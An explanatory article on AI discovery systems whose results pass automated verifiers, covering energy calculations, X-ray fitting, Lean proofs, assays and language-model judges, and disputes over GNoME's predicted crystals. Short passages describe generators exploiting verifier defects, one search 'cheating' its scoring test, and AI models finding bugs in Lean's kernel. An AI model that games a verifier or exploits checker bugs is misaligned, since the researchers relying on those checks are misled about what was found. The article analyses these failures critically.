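# Disputes over AI discovery claims that passed automated checks

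## What an automated verifier certifies and what it leaves open

In automated discovery, software proposes large numbers of candidate results, such as crystal structures, mathematical constructions, proofs or drug hypotheses, and an automatic test, called a *verifier*, filters them. Research that reports whatever passes a verifier is *verifier-gated discovery*. Between 2023 and 2026, specialists contested several prominent results that had passed their verifiers. They objected that the results were already known, wrong, impossible to make in the predicted form, or of little interest.

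A generator, now usually a language model or another neural network, produces candidates. The verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the researchers report those it accepts. Many systems also feed the accepted candidates back into the generator. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain the idea with a puzzle about graphs, which are points joined by lines. The goal is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming triangles or four-sided loops. A language model writes many small variations on a program that draws such graphs. An evaluator runs each program, counts the lines and subtracts a penalty for forbidden shapes. The model then varies the highest-scoring programs to produce the next batch.

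Checking an LLM's answers is harder than generating them. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) treats checking as the limiting factor and says that scientists can tell a supported answer from an invented one only by redoing the work.

### Four questions about a survivor

A claimed discovery raises four questions. *Validity* is whether the result is true as stated. *Novelty* is whether it was unknown to science, not just absent from the system's database. *Synthesizability* is whether chemists can make a predicted compound in the predicted form; other fields have equivalents, such as whether a drug that works in a dish works in a patient. *Significance* is whether specialists think the result matters for knowledge or use. A result can meet some of these criteria and fail others. For example, a correct proof may repeat one published fifty years earlier,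 and a newly predicted crystal may never form in the lab.

Six kinds of verifier recur in the disputes, and none of them settles all four questions.

| Verifier | Validity | Novelty | Practical realization | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy calculation | Partly: computed stability against listed competitors | No | Partly: filters out unlikely compounds | No |
| Automated X-ray analysis | Partly: the data fit the proposed structure | Only if the analysis also tries known materials | Partly: the lab made something, perhaps not the target | No |
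| Scoring program | Yes for the object in hand, if the score matches the problem | Only against a record that the user supplies | The object is already in hand | No |
| Proof checker | Yes for the formal statement | No | Does not arise | No |
| Cell assay | Partly: an effect in those cells | No | Partly: says little about patients | No |
| Language-model judge | An opinion | An opinion | An opinion | An opinion |

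### Computed stability

Density functional theory (DFT) is a quantum-mechanical method for computing the energy of an arrangement of atoms. *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the main method in computational materials science, a compromise between accuracy and computing time that still takes up to 45% of the computing hours on one British supercomputer. DFT energies are used to calculate a compound's formation energy, the change in energy when it forms from its pure elements. A negative value means that the compound has less energy than the separate elements. This is a weak test of stability, because the compound must also have less energy than every mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition.

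The *energy above the hull* measures how far a material's energy is above that of the most stable combination of known competing materials with the same overall composition. Suppose two elements, X and Y, form one known compound, XY, with a formation energy of −400 meV per atom relative to the pure elements (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt). On a plot of energy against the fraction of Y, mixtures of X and XY lie on a straight line from pure X, at 0 meV, to XY, at −400. At one quarter Y, the composition of X₃Y, the line is at −200. A candidate X₃Y with a computed energy of −150 is 50 meV per atom above the line. Although it has less energy than the pure elements, it is unstable because it could lower its energy by separating into X and XY.

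A candidate X₃Y at −230 would lie below the line. The lower boundary, the convex hull, would then pass through X₃Y. The candidate's energy above the hull would be zero, and a screening program would list it as stable.

Adding a compound that the database lacked, X₂Y at −320, lowers the hull. The line from X to X₂Y passes through −240 at one quarter Y, so the candidate, still at −230, is now 10 meV above the hull. Missing compounds can only make a candidate look more stable than it is, because a new entry can lower the hull but never raise it.

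Real databases show the same effect. In *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis*, An, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rechecked a published set of materials that had all counted as stable. One of them, VBr₅, rose from zero to 29 meV per atom above the convex hull once they included two other vanadium bromides from the same set. Of 603 distinct structures, 298 stayed stable on the fuller phase diagrams. Energy calculations do not check whether a material is already listed, so the team had first removed 72 duplicates and 75 materials already in the Materials Project, an open database of known and computed crystals. Of those 75, 59 were experimental structures.

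Calculated hull energies also contain errors. The Materials Project's *Glossary of Terms* puts their precision at several meV and warns of larger errors in certain chemistries. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) found that two DFT databases disagree by 6–8 meV per atom, and so counts anything within 25 meV of the hull as stable. By that standard, the 10 meV in the example above is too small to be decisive. The choice of approximation within DFT can change the result far more. In An and colleagues' calculations, NiCl₃ is stable under the common PBE approximation but 109 meV above the hull under SCAN, which is more accurate, and experiments have found only NiCl₂. The standard phase diagrams also describe matter at absolute zero, as the Materials Project's *Phase Diagrams (PDs)* explains.

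To save computing time, large searches often screen compounds with a machine-learning model before running DFT, which adds another source of error. Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues (2020), in *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies*, explain why a model with a respectable average error can still be bad at separating stable compounds from unstable ones. Formation energies in their data average about −1.4 electronvolts per atom, but the margins that decide stability average only 0.06, so an error of 0.1 that is small relative to the formation energy is larger than the average margin. DFT's errors partly cancel when one compares similar compounds, but the errors of the models they tested mostly did not.

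Even if the energy is right, stability does not establish that a material can be synthesized. Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, cite an earlier count of materials that chemists have reported: about half lie on the hull, and 90% of the rest lie within 67 meV per atom of it. A strict cutoff at zero would therefore exclude about half of known materials. A stable compound may also fail to form because the ingredients react to give something else first. LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃ are almost equally far above the hull (31 and 33 meV per atom), yet the recorded recipe for LaNb₃O₉ faces much stiffer competition from by-products. Rules of thumb differ. Schlesinger and colleagues treat anything beyond 100 meV as unlikely to be made, while the Materials Project gives 200 as a rough ceiling that varies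 with the chemistry. *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025) calls phase stability the "minimum assessment" for synthesizability, which seems about right. The claims for GNoME, Google DeepMind's crystal-prediction system, rest on phase-stability calculations.

### Disorder and X-ray patterns

The metal sites in a crystal can be compared to the squares of a chessboard. In an *ordered* crystal, sodium sits on every black square and potassium on every white one. In a *disordered* crystal, each square holds one metal or the other at random. For example, sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a single crystal in which the two metals share one kind of site at random, in any proportion. Crystallographers record such a site as, say, half sodium and half potassium.

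A standard DFT calculation needs a definite element at each position, so a mixed crystal, where different elements share the same positions, is normally computed as an ordered one. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, point out that the Materials Project contains no compositionally disordered compounds. A search can therefore predict an ordered crystal, find no match in the database and report a new compound, even though chemists have long known the disordered version. If the material is new only because it is ordered, the experimenter has to prove the order.

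Powder X-ray diffraction (XRD) is the usual technique for identifying a powder. X-rays scatter strongly from the powder at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. An analyst or a program computes the pattern a model structure would give, then adjusts the model until the computed pattern agrees with the measured one. This procedure is called Rietveld refinement.

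If two elements alternate like the colors on a chessboard, the pattern repeats every two squares instead of every one. This larger repeating unit can produce extra peaks in the X-ray diffraction pattern, so their absence is evidence against order. But if the two elements have nearly the same number of electrons, they scatter X-rays almost alike, and the extra peaks may be too weak to detect.

A good fit to a diffraction pattern doesn't prove that the proposed structure is correct, because different structures can give the same pattern. Dairaghi notes in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* that an unfamiliar pattern may come from a mixture of two known crystals. Leeman and colleagues therefore ask researchers to try to refute the structure they propose. Someone trying to make XYZ from three elements, for example, should check whether XY, XZ, YZ, leftover ingredients or contaminants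 explain the peaks just as well. A program that fits only the hoped-for structure skips this check, so it can't establish what the material is or whether it is new.

### Scores, proofs, assays and opinions

A scoring program's result is more reliable because anyone can inspect the object it scored. If a program outputs a graph with no triangles and a certain number of edges, anyone can check both properties. The check proves that such a graph exists, but not that one more edge is impossible or that the pattern continues for larger graphs. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) makes the same distinction between the explicit, checkable constructions that the search yields and the theorems that mathematicians must supply. Mathematicians must also write a score that reflects the problem they care about.

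Lean, a programming language and proof checker, accepts a proof only if every logical step follows. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. People writing Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library that, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), covers most undergraduate mathematics and a good part of graduate-level mathematics.

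Trust in Lean depends on its kernel, a small program that checks every proof. Kernels can have bugs, and AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists four kernels added in response for rechecking proofs, one of which has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency. Breitner, who led the work on that kernel, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being told to (*Riemann con leche*, Breitner, 2026). For practical purposes, a proof that several kernels accept is correct.

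Lean checks a proof against a *formal statement*, a theorem written in Lean's language, and a person has to judge whether that statement matches the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

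That slip would come to light, because no proof of the misstated theorem could pass. It is worse if an author accidentally adds a condition that no number meets, because the theorem becomes trivially true and Lean accepts a trivial proof. Misstatements like these come up in the disputes over AI mathematics. Reading the statement can also be slow. Xena describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* notes that formal checking pushes the sensitive decisions to the boundary of the formal system. In its scheme, a human approves or rejects each assumption before Lean checks what follows.

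Biology has no check this strict. A cell assay exposes cultured cells to a compound or a genetic change and measures a response, such as growth or death. Researchers choose the threshold for a "hit", and some hits occur by chance. *Inhibitors of the integrase–transportin-SR2 interaction block HIV nuclear import* illustrates the usual procedure with a related test that measures binding between two proteins. Its screen of 25,608 compounds gave 409 initial hits. Since false positives "often dominate initial hit lists", the researchers tested all 409 again in duplicate.

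Repeating an assay filters out accidental results but cannot show that the assay predicts anything about disease. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, distinguish reliability, which repetition tests, from *predictive validity*, the correlation between a candidate's rank in the test and its rank on the outcome that matters. In their model of drug development, where good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in that correlation can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of compounds screened.

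A language-model judge is the only verifier here that can address all four questions, but its answers may not be reliable. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) reports that language models tend to read signal into errors and to be too optimistic about mediocre results, and it treats checking correctness and checking scientific contribution as separate tasks. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) assumes that such judgments cannot reliably establish validity, so it uses the model only to look for errors and reject bad candidates while losing few good ones. Experts then review the remaining candidates and make the decision. This reduced the number of invalid candidates reaching the experts by an average of 46% compared with the baseline methods.

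### Why most survivors can be wrong

A verifier with low error rates can still pass more bad candidates than good ones. Suppose a generator produces 1,000,000 candidates, of which 10,000 (1%) are good. If the verifier passes 90% of the good candidates and 2% of the 990,000 bad ones, it passes 9,000 good candidates and 19,800 bad ones. About 31% of the 28,800 candidates that pass are good.

Scannell and Bosley write the same arithmetic as odds. To get the odds that a candidate that passes is good, they multiply the starting odds by the ratio of the pass rate for good candidates to the pass rate for bad ones. Here the starting odds are 1 to 99 and the ratio is 0.90/0.02, or 45. The verifier therefore raises the odds to 45 to 99, which is still worse than even.

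| Change to the example | Good survivors | Bad survivors | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| Verifier passes every good candidate | 10,000 | 19,800 | 34% |
| Verifier passes 0.1% of bad candidates | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| Only 0.1% of candidates are good | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |
| A second, independent test with the same rates | 8,100 | 396 | 95% |

The share of passing candidates that are good depends almost entirely on how often bad ones pass and how rare good ones were to begin with. Catching more of the good ones barely raises it. The remedy in the last row is harder than it looks because the second check must be independent of the first. A second energy calculation with the same missing competitors would repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

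Because stable compounds are rare, benchmark scores also overstate a verifier's reliability. Bartel and colleagues tested their models on a database in which about 40% of compounds were stable and still reported false-positive rates of 25–38%. They expect the stable fraction to be several orders of magnitude lower among all conceivable compounds.

The 31% measures only validity. If half of the 9,000 true claims were already in the literature, only 4,500 of the 28,800 that passed, or 16%, would be both true and new.

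### When the generator adapts to the verifier

The 2%, treated as a constant so far, is an average over the bad candidates the generator produces, so it can change if the generator learns from its scores. Such a generator drifts toward candidates that pass, whether they are correct or the verifier misses their errors.

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for a formula whose value would fall as a geometric procedure made progress. Early runs "cheated" by using the number of certain geometric objects created so far, which tracked how long the procedure had been running. A formula tied to such a counter can fall as required without measuring any geometry. The researchers spent most of the project redesigning the test until it matched the mathematical goal.

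The share of good candidates among the survivors can rise before it falls. Suppose half of the 19,800 bad survivors, 9,900, exploit a defect in the verifier and always pass, while the other half passed by chance. Suppose also that the generator imitates its survivors, so that each new million candidates has the proportions of the last set of survivors. In the second round, most of the candidates that resemble the lucky survivors fail, and the good share rises from 31% to 45%. After that, the exploits gain a little each round, because they always pass and good candidates pass only nine times in ten. The good share falls to 26% by the tenth round and 11% by the twentieth. Someone who checked a sample after round two would have concluded that the training was working.

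*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) is a mathematical model of systems that retrain on their own accepted output. In this model, if an accepted candidate's advantage over a good one not yet found grows by a constant factor each round, the gap widens exponentially. A factor of 1.5 per round compounds to more than fifty after ten rounds. The good candidate may then never appear. If the accepted candidate is an error, the system keeps regenerating it. Tying the generator to a fixed starting distribution limits the drift but does not remove errors already accepted.

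As the easy discoveries are made, a smaller share of the remaining candidates is good and new, so the verifier must let fewer bad ones through. In the example, keeping bad candidates to 10% of those that pass requires a verifier that passes no more than about one bad candidate in 1,000. Once only 0.1% of candidates are good and new, the limit is about one in 10,000. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. A proof checker can plausibly meet such a standard for a given formal statement, but it is hard to see how an energy calculation or a cell assay could.

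A stricter verifier does not always lead to better discoveries. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) reports an experiment in two domains that kept the same language model as generator and strengthened only the verifier, by adding constraints and adversarial stress tests. The chosen rules did no better on fresh data. A later analysis of the same experiment suggested that the problem was the pool of proposals, since the best of twenty random proposals beat the best of the model's twenty about half the time.

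## GNoME: crystals declared stable by calculation

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) had discovered millions of new materials. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million crystal structures with energies below the convex hull of the earlier databases. About 381,000 of them remained stable when the team compared the new structures with one another. The team counted 48,000 stable crystals known from all earlier experiments and computation. Within months, chemists objected that many of the 381,000 were trivial variants of known compounds or would never form as predicted.

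### From a billion candidates to 381,000

The team started from the 2021 versions of the Materials Project and a similar database, the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD), and generated candidates in two ways.

One way GNoME generated candidates was to swap elements in a known crystal. Ordinary substitution replaces every atom of an element. GNoME could also replace only some of them, turning A₂B₂X₆ into A₂BB′X₆, with a new element B′ in half of the B positions. The team also adjusted the odds to favor swaps that are rare in known crystals. This method produced more than a billion candidates. Partial replacement accounts for 232,477 of the final 381,000 crystals, or 61%. This matters for the later argument about disorder because partial replacement often puts two similar elements where the known crystal had one.

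The other route began with a chemical formula and no structure. When a neural network predicted that a formula was within 50 meV per atom of stability, the team generated 100 random arrangements of its atoms and relaxed them with DFT.

The team filtered the substituted crystals with graph neural networks trained to predict a crystal's total energy. These networks treat atoms as nodes and link near neighbors. Ten networks scored each candidate. The team then used DFT to compute energies for the promising ones, and used the results as training data and as new starting crystals for substitution. Over six rounds, the networks' average error fell from 21 to 11 meV per atom. The share of selected candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80% for the substituted crystals, and from under 3% to 33% for the formula-only route. These percentages measure how well the networks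 predict DFT results, not how often a chemist could make the compounds.

The 2.2 million structures reported in headlines all lay below the hull of the earlier databases. Once the team had added them all, its final calculation placed about 83% of them above the new hull, though some of those may still exist. The additions also displaced at least 5,000 older "stable" materials, and Merchant and colleagues accept that future discoveries could displace theirs.

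### The evidence for the list

In the company's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (2023), Merchant and Cubuk equated the 2.2 million crystals with nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. The figure seems to come from comparing these predictions with those of earlier computer searches, which they credit with 28,000 new materials in about a decade. At 2,800 a year, 2.2 million would take 786 years, and the 380,000 on the final hull would take 136.

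The experimental evidence is that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the GNoME structures. These structures include Li₄MgGe₂S₇, an optical material, and Mo₅GeB₂, a superconductor, both published in 2021. The team found the matches by searching the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which collects structures determined by experiment, in January 2023. After rounding formulas to whole numbers, they found 4,235 compositions in common with GNoME. They could compare structures for 4,180 of these, and 736 matched. Merchant and Cubuk described all 736 as the product of concurrent work, but according to the paper's methods section, only 184 were discoveries made since the project began.

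The other 552 were presumably already in the literature but missing from the database snapshots the team used. They are decent evidence that the method can find real crystals, because it predicted them without starting from them. But "new" in these cases meant only that the crystal was absent from two databases. The remaining 3,444 comparisons, where the formula matched but the structure did not, are harder to interpret. Merchant and colleagues call their matching conservative and treat 736 as a lower bound, so some of the 3,444 may be the same crystal described differently. In others, the real structure may differ from the predicted one.

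Matches of this kind cannot give a success rate, since nobody recorded the attempts that failed.

Merchant and colleagues also repeated some calculations with r²SCAN, a more accurate approximation than the one they had used for the search. Of the two- and three-element crystals, 84% still came out stable, as did 86.8% of the four-element crystals they tested. GNoME's database already held 2,202 of the 3,182 compositions that the Materials Project had added since 2021, and 91% of those had the same structure in both. The Materials Project also lists computed crystals, so part of that agreement may be between two calculations.

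### What two chemists found in the list

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the entries as experimental chemists would. They read the first 250 of the 2,047 compounds in GNoME Explorer, a browsable archive within the Materials Project, and ten drawn at random from the full list of 384,870. They looked for compounds that were *credible* (chemists could make them), *novel* (more than trivial extensions of known compounds) and *useful* (with some evidence of a function), and found "scant evidence" of any that met all three criteria.

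The predicted compound TbSmF₃₀ is not credible. Terbium and samarium normally take about three fluorine atoms each, which leaves 24 extra. The predicted structure contains many F₂ molecules, some isolated and some bridging the metal atoms, and no known fluoride has either feature. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect that the error comes from how such calculations handle gases. If the computed energy of fluorine gas is too high, a crystal that merely traps fluorine will appear more stable than it is.

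K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ is believable but hardly novel. Arsenates often share their structures with phosphates, and chemists reported K₃Nd(PO₄)₂ in 1976. The phosphate's repeating unit measures 9.5 by 5.6 by 7.4 ångströms, compared with 9.8 by 5.8 by 7.6 predicted for the arsenate.

The objection to AcPO₃ is that it is impractical, because every isotope of actinium is intensely radioactive and a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it. The list has roughly 6,754 actinium compounds. Including promethium and protactinium compounds brings the total to 18,138, and another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Compounds of these six elements make up about 11% of the list.

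TbSmSeO₂ is an example of the most common complaint. The prediction puts terbium and samarium on separate sites, although the two ions have the same charge and nearly the same radius (0.92 and 0.96 ångströms). In a real crystal they would almost certainly mix, producing an ordinary member of a known family of compounds with the La₂SeO₂ structure.

Cheetham and Seshadri also found a counterpart in the ICSD for all ten compounds in the random sample. For example, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ corresponds to Zr₄Ir₂N, which has been in the literature since the 1960s. Hafnium and zirconium are almost interchangeable, and niobium probably mixes with them in a compound like this. Counting all three as one metal M gives M₁₆Ir₈N₄, or M₄Ir₂N. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than 74% of the entries had such a counterpart, a random ten would all have one less than 5% of the time. The 250 Explorer entries can't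 support a similar estimate, because the two chemists were looking for obvious faults there.

They checked the symmetry of the whole list. Many crystals have an inversion center, a point through which every atom has an identical partner on the opposite side. The two most common symmetry types in the ICSD both have one, and each accounts for about 8% of structures there but only 1.56% and 0.7% of GNoME's list, respectively. GNoME's four most common types, which cover about a third of its list, all lack an inversion center, whereas only one of the ICSD's top 24 does. Artificial ordering would produce this pattern, because when two metals that would mix are assigned to separate sites, an atom's partner across the center may be a different element, which breaks the symmetry.

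Cheetham and Seshadri thought the overall compositions were credible, called one match to a complicated family of alloys impressive, and expected the list to include some truly novel compounds, though they had yet to find a striking one.

### Google DeepMind's reply

Google DeepMind told 404 Media, for *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* (2024), that it stood by all the claims in the paper. It added that scientists around the world had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. The company also said that the use of known structures with different elements was by design.

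That last answer is somewhat persuasive. Cheetham and Seshadri count a new composition in a known structure type as a new compound. Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues (2025) also distinguish new compositions from new structures in *Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age*, and note that keeping a parent structure makes a search less risky. If someone made K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂, it would be a new compound, though not an interesting one.

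The answer does not resolve the problem with TbSmSeO₂, which is distinctive only if its two metals occupy separate sites, or with chemically implausible entries. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, pointed 404 Media to H₂O₁₁, which has the composition of one water molecule and five oxygen molecules. He took it as a sign that nobody had done basic quality control. 404 Media printed no reply from the company about disorder.

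Part of the dispute is over what to call the entries. Cheetham and Seshadri would call them proposed compounds, and Antypov and colleagues reserve "discovery" for a material that someone has made. Merchant and Cubuk described the 380,000 predicted crystals both as candidates for synthesis and as an addition to the viable materials "known to humanity". The GNoME paper lists synthesizability and the entropy of mixed atomic arrangements among its open problems.

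Researchers also disagree about how many of the structures are new. Merchant and colleagues counted more than 45,500 new structural prototypes, compared with 8,000 in the Materials Project. Cheetham and Seshadri expected few new structure types, and Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, judge that AI models have so far produced new compositions within known families. Artificial ordering may explain much of the disagreement. AcEr₃B₂₄, for example, is a familiar hexaboride in which the assumed order of actinium and erbium makes the repeating unit four times as long. A program that classifies crystals by symmetry could easily count that as a new prototype.

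Zhang and colleagues found a new structure type, in GdNiSn₄, by exploratory synthesis. DFT puts the compound exactly on the convex hull, so it would have passed an energy check, but the Materials Project did not list it because the searches had not proposed it.

### What a zero-temperature calculation leaves out

At a given temperature *T*, a crystal tends toward the form with the lowest free energy, *F* = *E* − *TS*. DFT calculates the energy *E*. The entropy *S* depends on how many arrangements of the atoms are possible, and the *TS* term disappears at absolute zero.

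If elements A and B each fill half of *N* sites of the same kind at random, there are roughly 2^*N* possible arrangements for large *N*. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant *k* times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements, so *S* = *Nk* ln 2. Mixing therefore lowers the free energy at temperature *T* by up to *kT* ln 2 per shared site. For unequal proportions *x* and 1 − *x*, the reduction is smaller and equals −*kT*[*x* ln *x* + (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *x*)].

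At 1,000 °C, a common temperature for making such compounds, *T* is 1,273 kelvin and *kT* is about 110 meV. Multiplying by ln 2 (0.693) gives 76 meV per shared site. If 2 of every 10 atoms in the crystal sit on shared sites, the gain averages 15 meV per atom.

| Case | Temperature | Atoms on shared sites | Maximum gain per atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic crystal | 25 °C | 2 of 10 | 4 meV |
| Generic crystal | 1,000 °C | 2 of 10 | 15 meV |
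| TbSmSeO₂ | 1,000 °C | 2 of 5 | 30 meV |

These values are upper limits, because real atoms influence their neighbors and some arrangements are less likely than others. *Classification and statistical analysis of structural disorder in crystalline materials* (Antypov, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes corrections to the standard entropy calculation for disordered crystals. Even so, 15 meV exceeds the average error of GNoME's networks and is far above the 1 meV tolerance of the list that DeepMind later released.

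For ordered TbSmSeO₂ to be more stable than a disordered version at 1,000 °C, keeping terbium and samarium on separate sites would have to lower the energy by about 30 meV per atom, which is hard to believe for ions this similar. Cooling favors order again, but by then the atoms may move too slowly to rearrange.

Leaving out entropy does not always count against a prediction. Entropy can stabilize a composition slightly above the zero-temperature hull, so a chemist who mixes the ingredients for a GNoME formula may well get a single compound, though its structure would differ from the predicted one. This fits Cheetham and Seshadri's view that the compositions are credible.

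Disorder undermines GNoME's count of new compounds, because a disordered crystal can usually contain its metals in a continuous range of proportions. One GNoME entry, TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄, is a version of the known type Ln₃Co, where Ln stands for any of the similar rare-earth metals. Its repeating unit has 12 rare-earth atoms. Choosing three metals from the 15 that Cheetham and Seshadri treat as near-equivalents, and dividing the 12 positions among them, gives 455 × 55 = 25,025 different formulas. A chemist would regard these as blends within one family, but a search that compares formulas could list each as a new compound.

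### How much of the list would be disordered

A group led by Johannes Margraf at the University of Bayreuth estimated the extent of the problem in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025). They trained a neural network to predict from a formula alone whether different elements would share a site. Their data came from the ICSD, where 47% of all entries have some form of disorder. They kept 118,684 structures measured at room temperature and normal pressure, and set aside those with partly empty sites. Of the rest, 35% had elements sharing a site.

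The classifier correctly labeled 90% of the test structures withheld from training. Labeling every structure ordered would have been correct for 65%, and a rule based only on the pair of elements most prone to mix was correct for 75%. Jakob and colleagues then applied the classifier to GNoME's released list, which by February 2025 had 554,054 structures within 1 meV per atom of the hull. It labeled 84% of them disordered with a probability cutoff of 50%, and 80% with a cutoff of 70%. At the stricter cutoff, it wrongly flagged just under 5% of the ordered crystals in the test set. It labeled 39–47% of Materials Project compounds disordered, depending on the cutoff, excluding those also in the ICSD.

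False alarms at the measured rate cannot explain a figure this high. If the classifier caught every disordered compound and wrongly flagged 5% of the ordered ones, a result of 80% would imply that 79% were truly disordered. If it missed some disordered compounds, the true share would be higher. The true share could be as low as half only if the classifier wrongly flagged at least 60% of the ordered GNoME compounds.

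However, the classifier's error rate might be much higher on GNoME than on the test set, because GNoME's formulas are unlike those in the ICSD. Jakob and colleagues therefore consider their estimate significantly uncertain. As a limited check, they ran the classifier on Cheetham and Seshadri's ten random compounds, and it classified nine as disordered. The tenth contains actinium, for which the ICSD has few examples.

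The ICSD also contains only compounds that people have made, so the classifier learned only from compositions that form a compound. Some GNoME compositions may not form a single compound, so the 80–84% is best read as an estimate of how many would be disordered if they formed.

Jakob and colleagues offer two reasons for the high share. First, many GNoME compounds have four or more elements, which makes it more likely that two of the elements are similar enough to mix. Second, GNoME's novelty filter accepted substitutions only if the formula was missing from the Materials Project and OQMD. Both databases grew out of the ordered part of the ICSD, so the filter favored formulas of disordered compounds.

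How much the disorder matters depends on what the predictions are used for. The University of Bayreuth, announcing the study, warned that most materials in the database could have markedly different properties from those predicted. Jakob and colleagues are milder in the paper, where they call databases like GNoME invaluable and say that an ordered model can still give some idea of a disordered material's properties. For some properties, though, the ordered model would be completely misleading. For example, a crystal can produce a voltage when squeezed only if it lacks an inversion center. The predicted TbSmSeO₂ lacks one, but its disordered version would have one. A search for crystals with this property would therefore select TbSmSeO₂ because of an order that probably isn't there.

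### Attempts to make predicted compounds

The closest available estimate of a success rate comes from a test of compounds in other databases. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 three-element compounds listed as stable or nearly stable in the Materials Project, OQMD or Alexandria. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week, and compared the samples' X-ray patterns with models of ordered and disordered crystals.

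Three of the 34 were previously unreported compounds with a predicted stable structure: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Ten formed a disordered version of the predicted structure, and eleven separated into several phases. Three others were compounds that chemists had already reported. One of these, YSnCu, was already in the ICSD, but the Materials Project had labeled it theoretical.

The experiment also tested the disorder classifier, with mostly good results. The classifier had assigned a probability of disorder above 50% to nine of the ten disordered products, and 20% or less to all six compounds that formed a predicted stable structure. But it had also assigned 20% or less to nine of the eleven that separated into several phases, so a prediction of order did not guarantee that the compound would form. The test was not entirely neutral, because the team had used the classifier to choose some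 of the targets. A compound that fails to form in an arc furnace may also still form by a slower route.

Predictions based on computed stability can be much more reliable in a narrow field. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe earlier work by Gautier and co-workers, who studied only one well-understood family of three-element compounds and calculated the competing phases in each system themselves. They tried to make 16 predicted compounds, and 15 formed with the predicted order. Cheetham and Seshadri's main recommendation for GNoME was similarly to build in what chemists already know, starting with which elements are nearly interchangeable.

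Little evidence about GNoME's own compounds has appeared since publication. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compares the released list with the ICSD and finds that laboratories had recently made 17 of the structures. It also uses a machine-learning model to select the GNoME entries most likely to be makeable. Of the four-element compounds the model selects, 81% contain three or more metals, compared with 23% of the four-element compounds that chemists have made. Mixing is a particular risk in compounds with that many metals, so I would not read the selection as a list of likely successes.

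A match with the ICSD also does not show whether GNoME prompted anyone to make the compound. One critic wrote in the forum post *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* that they knew of no new material that had come from the project.

### Duplicates and the call for retraction

Mathematicians also objected to the GNoME paper. Chawla's *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* (2025), published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December, reported calls for *Nature* to retract it. Vitaliy Kurlin and colleagues at the University of Liverpool had compared the geometry of GNoME's stable crystals and found that more than 10% might be near-duplicates of existing crystals. They also found exact duplicates within GNoME's list: 1,224 pairs, 43 triplets and one set of four.

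The two findings are not equally important. Kurlin's near-duplicates include crystals that differ only by the substitution of one or two atoms with another element, which is how GNoME generated many of its candidates. This finding repeats Cheetham and Seshadri's objection about novelty and adds a count, so DeepMind's "by design" answer applies equally to it.

The exact duplicates look more like an error. If the groups do not overlap, they amount to about 1,300 surplus entries, or 0.3% of the list. Jakob and colleagues found that every structure in the released list had a unique composition, so the duplicates are presumably crystals with different elements in identical positions. Kurlin's co-author Daniel Widdowson pointed out that DFT should have shifted the atoms at least slightly after each swap of elements. Identical coordinates therefore suggest an error in the calculation or record keeping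 for those entries, though they do not show that the rest of the list has the same problem.

Curators of the Cambridge Structural Database, a collection of experimental structures that the article also criticized, responded in February 2026 with *Duplicate dilemma*. Johnson, Bruno and colleagues asked when near-duplicates should be a concern and gave the example of ROY, a compound with more than 90 structure determinations in their database. Repeated measurements of one substance are useful in an experimental archive, but each repeat inflates the total in a list meant to show how many crystals were discovered.

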